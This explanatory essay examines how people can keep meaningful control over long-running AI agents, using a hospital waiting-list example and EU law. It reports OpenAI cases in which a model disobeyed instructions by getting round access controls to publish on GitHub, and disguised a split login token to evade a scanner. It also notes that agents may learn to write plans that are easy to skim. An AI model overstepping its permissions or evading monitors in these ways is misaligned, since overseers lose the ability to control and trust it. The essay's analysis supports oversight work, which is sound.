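A correct verdict that reaches the hospital on Monday may come too late to affect Saturday's operations. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a real case of this. The company was testing an unreleased model, built to work alone for very long periods, on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told the model to post its results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the model followed the contest's instructions, which asked for results on GitHub. The model got round the software meant to block outside access and published its method. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record entries cite it.

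OpenAI judged the action correctly but could no longer take the method back. Conversely, a manager may have a button that stops the agent but be unable to tell when to press it. Zhu and Cai call it an error to treat an available takeover button as proof of effective control.

### What a judge needs in order to control an agent

A judge has *meaningful control* over an agent if she has evidence she can use, time to assess it, authority to intervene and a way to change what happens. Gaube and colleagues add that she must be willing to intervene and have the skill to do it. They warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it. For example, if a hospital manager has to sign every batch of closed records, her signature is a formality when her superiors have already promised the closures to the health ministry and will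 overrule her if she objects.

Whether she has enough time depends on the harm as well as on her own speed:

time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time until the harm is permanent

Suppose the agent closes a record two weeks after sending a letter. Staff phone a sample of patients four weeks later, managers meet two weeks after that, and the records reopen the following week. A patient with a worn hip has lost seven weeks, while one with glaucoma may also have lost some sight. Glaucoma progresses no faster when the agent is more capable, but if the agent's work takes longer to assess, the delay before correction, on the left side of the inequality, grows.

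*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a related definition from philosophy, with two conditions. The system must *track* the relevant people's reasons, meaning it would behave differently if those reasons were different. At least one person must also understand the system and be in a position to take responsibility for what it does. The managers can test the first condition by extending the deadline for replies from two weeks to six and checking whether the agent waits.

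### Four arrangements

A principal who approves the whole plan sees what the agent proposes before it acts. Reading the plan takes time and delays the work. The check fails if she misjudges the plan or the agent departs from it. Growing capability probably weakens this check most, because everything depends on her understanding the plan.

Even an honest agent must often change an approved plan, for example when a surgeon falls ill or an anaesthetist refuses to work on Saturdays. If the agent has to ask about every change, the managers are again approving single actions, which tires them. But their approval covers very little if the agent can change anything without asking. They could instead approve the plan together with a list of changes the agent may make alone. The agent might be allowed to move a session to another day, but not to alter the rule about who loses a place. The model in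 the contest shows why such a list helps. It abandoned its plan to post the results on Slack when it read the contest's instructions, so approval of that plan would not have covered what it did instead.

A principal who sets limits in advance doesn't have to follow the agent's plan. She knows what the agent may do because she wrote the list, and she learns later what it did. Writing the list takes thought, and limits also prevent some good actions. They fail where the list has a gap, since the agent could strike off hundreds of sick patients without breaking any rule the managers had written. Limits also depend on enforcement. The managers rely on the agent's obedience if they only tell it not to close records, but not if the hospital's software gives it no permission to close them. Permissions hold up fairly well as agents improve, because they work even when nobody understands the plan,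 but they still need maintenance. OpenAI's model took an hour to find the hole that let it reach GitHub, whereas earlier models had given up.

Someone who monitors the agent sees its actions as it takes them and can interrupt. This requires either a person's constant attention or an AI monitor with a person to answer its alarms. It fails if a harmful step looks ordinary or the interruption comes too late. An interruption can also do damage. If the managers halt the agent after it has cancelled Tuesday's operations but before it has rebooked them, the patients have no date for surgery. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, point out that an automatic stop works only if someone has foreseen the events that should trigger it, and that undoing an agent's actions requires a safe earlier state to return to. More capable agents do more in an hour and act in less familiar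 ways, so a human monitor falls behind. An AI monitor may keep up, but it may make the same mistakes as the agent.

A principal who audits results learns what happened, but auditing takes follow-up work and can't prevent harm done in the meantime. An audit controls only what the agent does next, and only if somebody acts on the findings. In an example from Gaube and colleagues, a hospital committee responds to a pattern of errors by limiting a diagnostic program to certain groups of patients. Audits fail when the agent can influence the evidence or the harm is permanent. Greater capability weakens audits less than it weakens plan approval, as long as the agent can't influence the evidence. An auditor can easily understand a patient who says on the telephone that she still needs surgery, however sophisticated the agent is, but a faster agent will have done more before anyone calls her.

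### Monitoring a sequence of actions

A check on single actions can also miss the purpose of a series of actions, as happened with OpenAI's long-running model. While working on a problem, the model found that other systems had submitted successful solutions privately, and it tried to fetch them from the server that evaluated the answers. A scanner detected a login token and blocked the attempt. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and joined them only when its program ran, so the scanner never encountered the whole token. The model wrote in both its reasoning and its comments to the user that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

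After incidents like these, OpenAI paused internal access to the model. It built new tests from the failures it had seen and trained the model to retain its instructions during long tasks. It also gave users a better view of what the model was doing. A new monitor analyzes the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the model may continue.

OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of tasks in which the model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One missed action was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill on the machine it was using. The command timed out and never ran, so luck may partly explain the low severity rating.

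OpenAI then restored limited access, and on 20 July 2026 it reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. This is encouraging, but the account comes from the developer and gives no counts. OpenAI had also changed the model, the monitor and the users' controls together, so it is unclear how much the monitor contributed.

Because a person makes the final decision, the number of false alarms matters. Suppose 5 of 1,000 sessions cross a boundary, and the monitor pauses 4 of them along with 2 per cent of the harmless ones. Users get about 24 alarms, of which one in six is real. If the monitor paused only 0.5 per cent of harmless sessions, nearly half of about nine alarms would be real, and users would have more reason to read them. OpenAI made its first version deliberately cautious and has since been reducing unnecessary interruptions. It says it is doing this without weakening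 the safeguards, which is hard for outsiders to check.

### Limits beforehand or attention during the work

Baum and colleagues argue that people cannot supervise agents adequately just by reacting to the agents' actions. Reviewing every action would defeat the purpose of delegating, while reviewing only overall patterns reveals some harms after they have happened. Baum and colleagues propose *anticipatory oversight*, in which the principal sets the terms of the work beforehand, inspects what the agent did, and revises the terms for the next round.

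For the hospital, these terms would include the purpose of getting people who need surgery treated sooner, and the limits on what the agent may change. They would also include considerations for cases that no rule covers, for example, that a patient nobody can reach has not declined an operation. They would specify when the agent must stop and ask. Anticipatory oversight therefore still involves people during the work, but at points the principal has chosen in advance.

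Baum and colleagues illustrate the need for inspection with an agent that manages a research leader's correspondence. The agent declines meetings for good reasons, such as a full diary or short notice. Because students tend to ask late, over a week it disproportionately refuses students asking for supervision. The researcher might have accepted each refusal on its own, but she would object to the pattern. She had never written down that students should come first, and she can discover that omission by inspecting the agent's decisions.

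Mitchell and colleagues worry more about what happens to the person. They apply Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that the more an automated system does, the less practised its operators are when they have to step in. A manager who has not drawn up a theatre timetable for three years will be worse at spotting a bad one. Training can add to the problem if developers count quick approvals as success, because agents may then learn to write plans that are easy to skim, which get even less scrutiny.

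Proposed remedies include having reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's, planting known errors to test whether reviewers notice, and having staff regularly do the work without AI. Some of the evidence that skills decline comes from self-reports and early studies of other uses of AI, so it does not show how quickly people who oversee agents lose their skills.

Both groups accept that people are poor at watching automated work for long, and Mitchell and colleagues also recommend limits on what agents may do without approval. The groups disagree about how much human judgment is needed while an agent works. Mitchell and colleagues think people have to assess an agent's actions as it works, because nobody can list every possible failure beforehand, and they want designers and employers to make that assessment possible. Baum and colleagues think people should put in most of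 the effort before and after the work.

Bainbridge's argument also applies to anticipatory oversight, since a manager who has lost touch with scheduling will write worse limits and miss more when she inspects the results. In Yan's experiment, people who wrote rules in advance blocked fewer excessive actions than people who decided on each action. But the experiment lasted one simulated day, too short to show whether people write better rules after several rounds of inspection. Neither group has tested its full proposal on a deployed agent. The case for attention during the work is strongest where a harm is hard to name in advance and becomes permanent before the next inspection.

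Baum and colleagues' proposal requires that a principal can state her reasons in a form the agent can use, compare the agent's record with those reasons, and make revisions take effect. They think current systems probably do not meet these requirements, and that organisations should postpone high-risk uses until they do, even if the principal has set limits. In their view, a principal who did everything right still owes an explanation to anyone the agent harms, though she is not necessarily to blame. Their account covers a single human principal and would need further work to cover an institution such as a hospital.

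### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, most AI agents count as AI systems under the Act but not necessarily as high-risk ones. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, override or reverse it, and stop the system in a safe state. These abilities give overseers usable evidence and a way to change what happens. Another article requires the organisation that uses the system to choose overseers with the competence and authority to act. Article 14's list does not include having enough time to use these abilities.

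None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but companies were concerned about the lack of standards and technical guidelines, according to Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI*. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them. The National Law Review reports that they now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028.

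Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that Article 14 suits agents, because it relies on people being able to follow a system's behaviour as it happens and to stop or reverse it. They also find that the Act requires providers to specify oversight measures but doesn't clearly require users to carry them out. Baum and colleagues are more optimistic, and think that anticipatory oversight is compatible with Article 14 and that setting the terms of the work could be part of the user's existing duties.

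The article requires approval before action only when a system identifies someone biometrically, for example by their face. At least two competent people must separately confirm the identification. National or EU law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

### Matching checks to tasks

Whether results are visible, prompt, attributable, outside the agent's influence and correctable helps to decide which checks a task needs.

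| Task | Visible | Prompt | Attributable | Outside the agent's influence | Correctable | Suitable checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software change with tests | Yes, for faults the tests cover | Within minutes | Yes, a log shows every edited line | Only if the agent cannot edit the tests | Usually, but not if data leaks | Protected tests, then gradual release |
| Large payment | Yes | Same day, but after the money has gone | Yes | Yes, if the bank keeps the record | Often not | A spending cap, and approval of each payment above it |
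| Public-health policy | Partly, through surveys and health records | After years | Only with a comparison group | Only if others collect the figures | The policy is, lost health is not | Approval, trial areas, independent statistics |
| Hospital list | Operations are, patients wrongly removed are not | List at once, health after months | Partly | No, the agent edits the list | Records are, lost sight is not | Different checks for each part of the plan |

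Capability alone does not determine which row is hardest to judge. Zhu and Cai suggest that a narrow coding agent with tests and a record of its changes may be easier to verify than a stronger general agent that operates an account through its screen. The outcome of the payment is easy to judge, but only after the money has gone, so the principal has to check the payment beforehand, using account details she did not get from the agent. Approving a public-health policy relies on a weak forecast, so the policy also needs a trial.

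The three parts of the agent's plan for the hospital list need different checks. Saturday sessions meet most of the conditions, because theatre staff can record the operations themselves, the figures arrive every week, and the managers can cancel the sessions. A limit on overtime and a monthly comparison with weekday sessions should be enough. Staff can correct a merged referral only if the originals are kept, so the hospital's software should let the agent link two referrals but never delete one. A clerk can then check a random sample of a hundred linked pairs.

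The letters fail most of the conditions, but the managers can change that. They could remove the agent's permission to close records, and have the software mark patients who don't reply as "unconfirmed" without changing their place or original date. A mistake then does a patient no harm until a member of staff closes the record. The agent should also stop sending letters and alert a manager if, say, more than 5 per cent come back undelivered.

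Staff can now telephone patients while the verdict still matters. If each of the 800 patients who did not reply takes ten minutes, including repeated attempts, the calls take

800 × 10 = 8,000 minutes ≈ 133 hours

or between three and four weeks for one clerk. If the answers match those of the hundred patients in the earlier sample, 240 people still want surgery, 240 do not, and staff cannot reach 320. The hospital can safely close 240 records instead of 800. The list stays 560 names longer than under the agent's rule, and at least 240 of those names belong to people who want an operation.

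If the agent covered a region with 20 such hospitals, the same calls would take about 2,700 hours. The managers might then call everyone with a condition that can cause permanent harm, such as glaucoma, and a random sample of the rest. Patients who weren't called would stay unconfirmed until they replied or a doctor confirmed they no longer needed surgery.

The permission and the random calls would work almost as well with a more capable agent, provided that the software is secure and the agent has no part in the calls. The managers, however, would judge its proposals less reliably. They could slow that decline by having staff draw up one surgical list by hand every month, as Mitchell and colleagues' advice implies. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that nobody who benefits from an approval should give it. If the hospital earns money for each record it closes, the manager whose budget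 receives the money should not decide which records to close.
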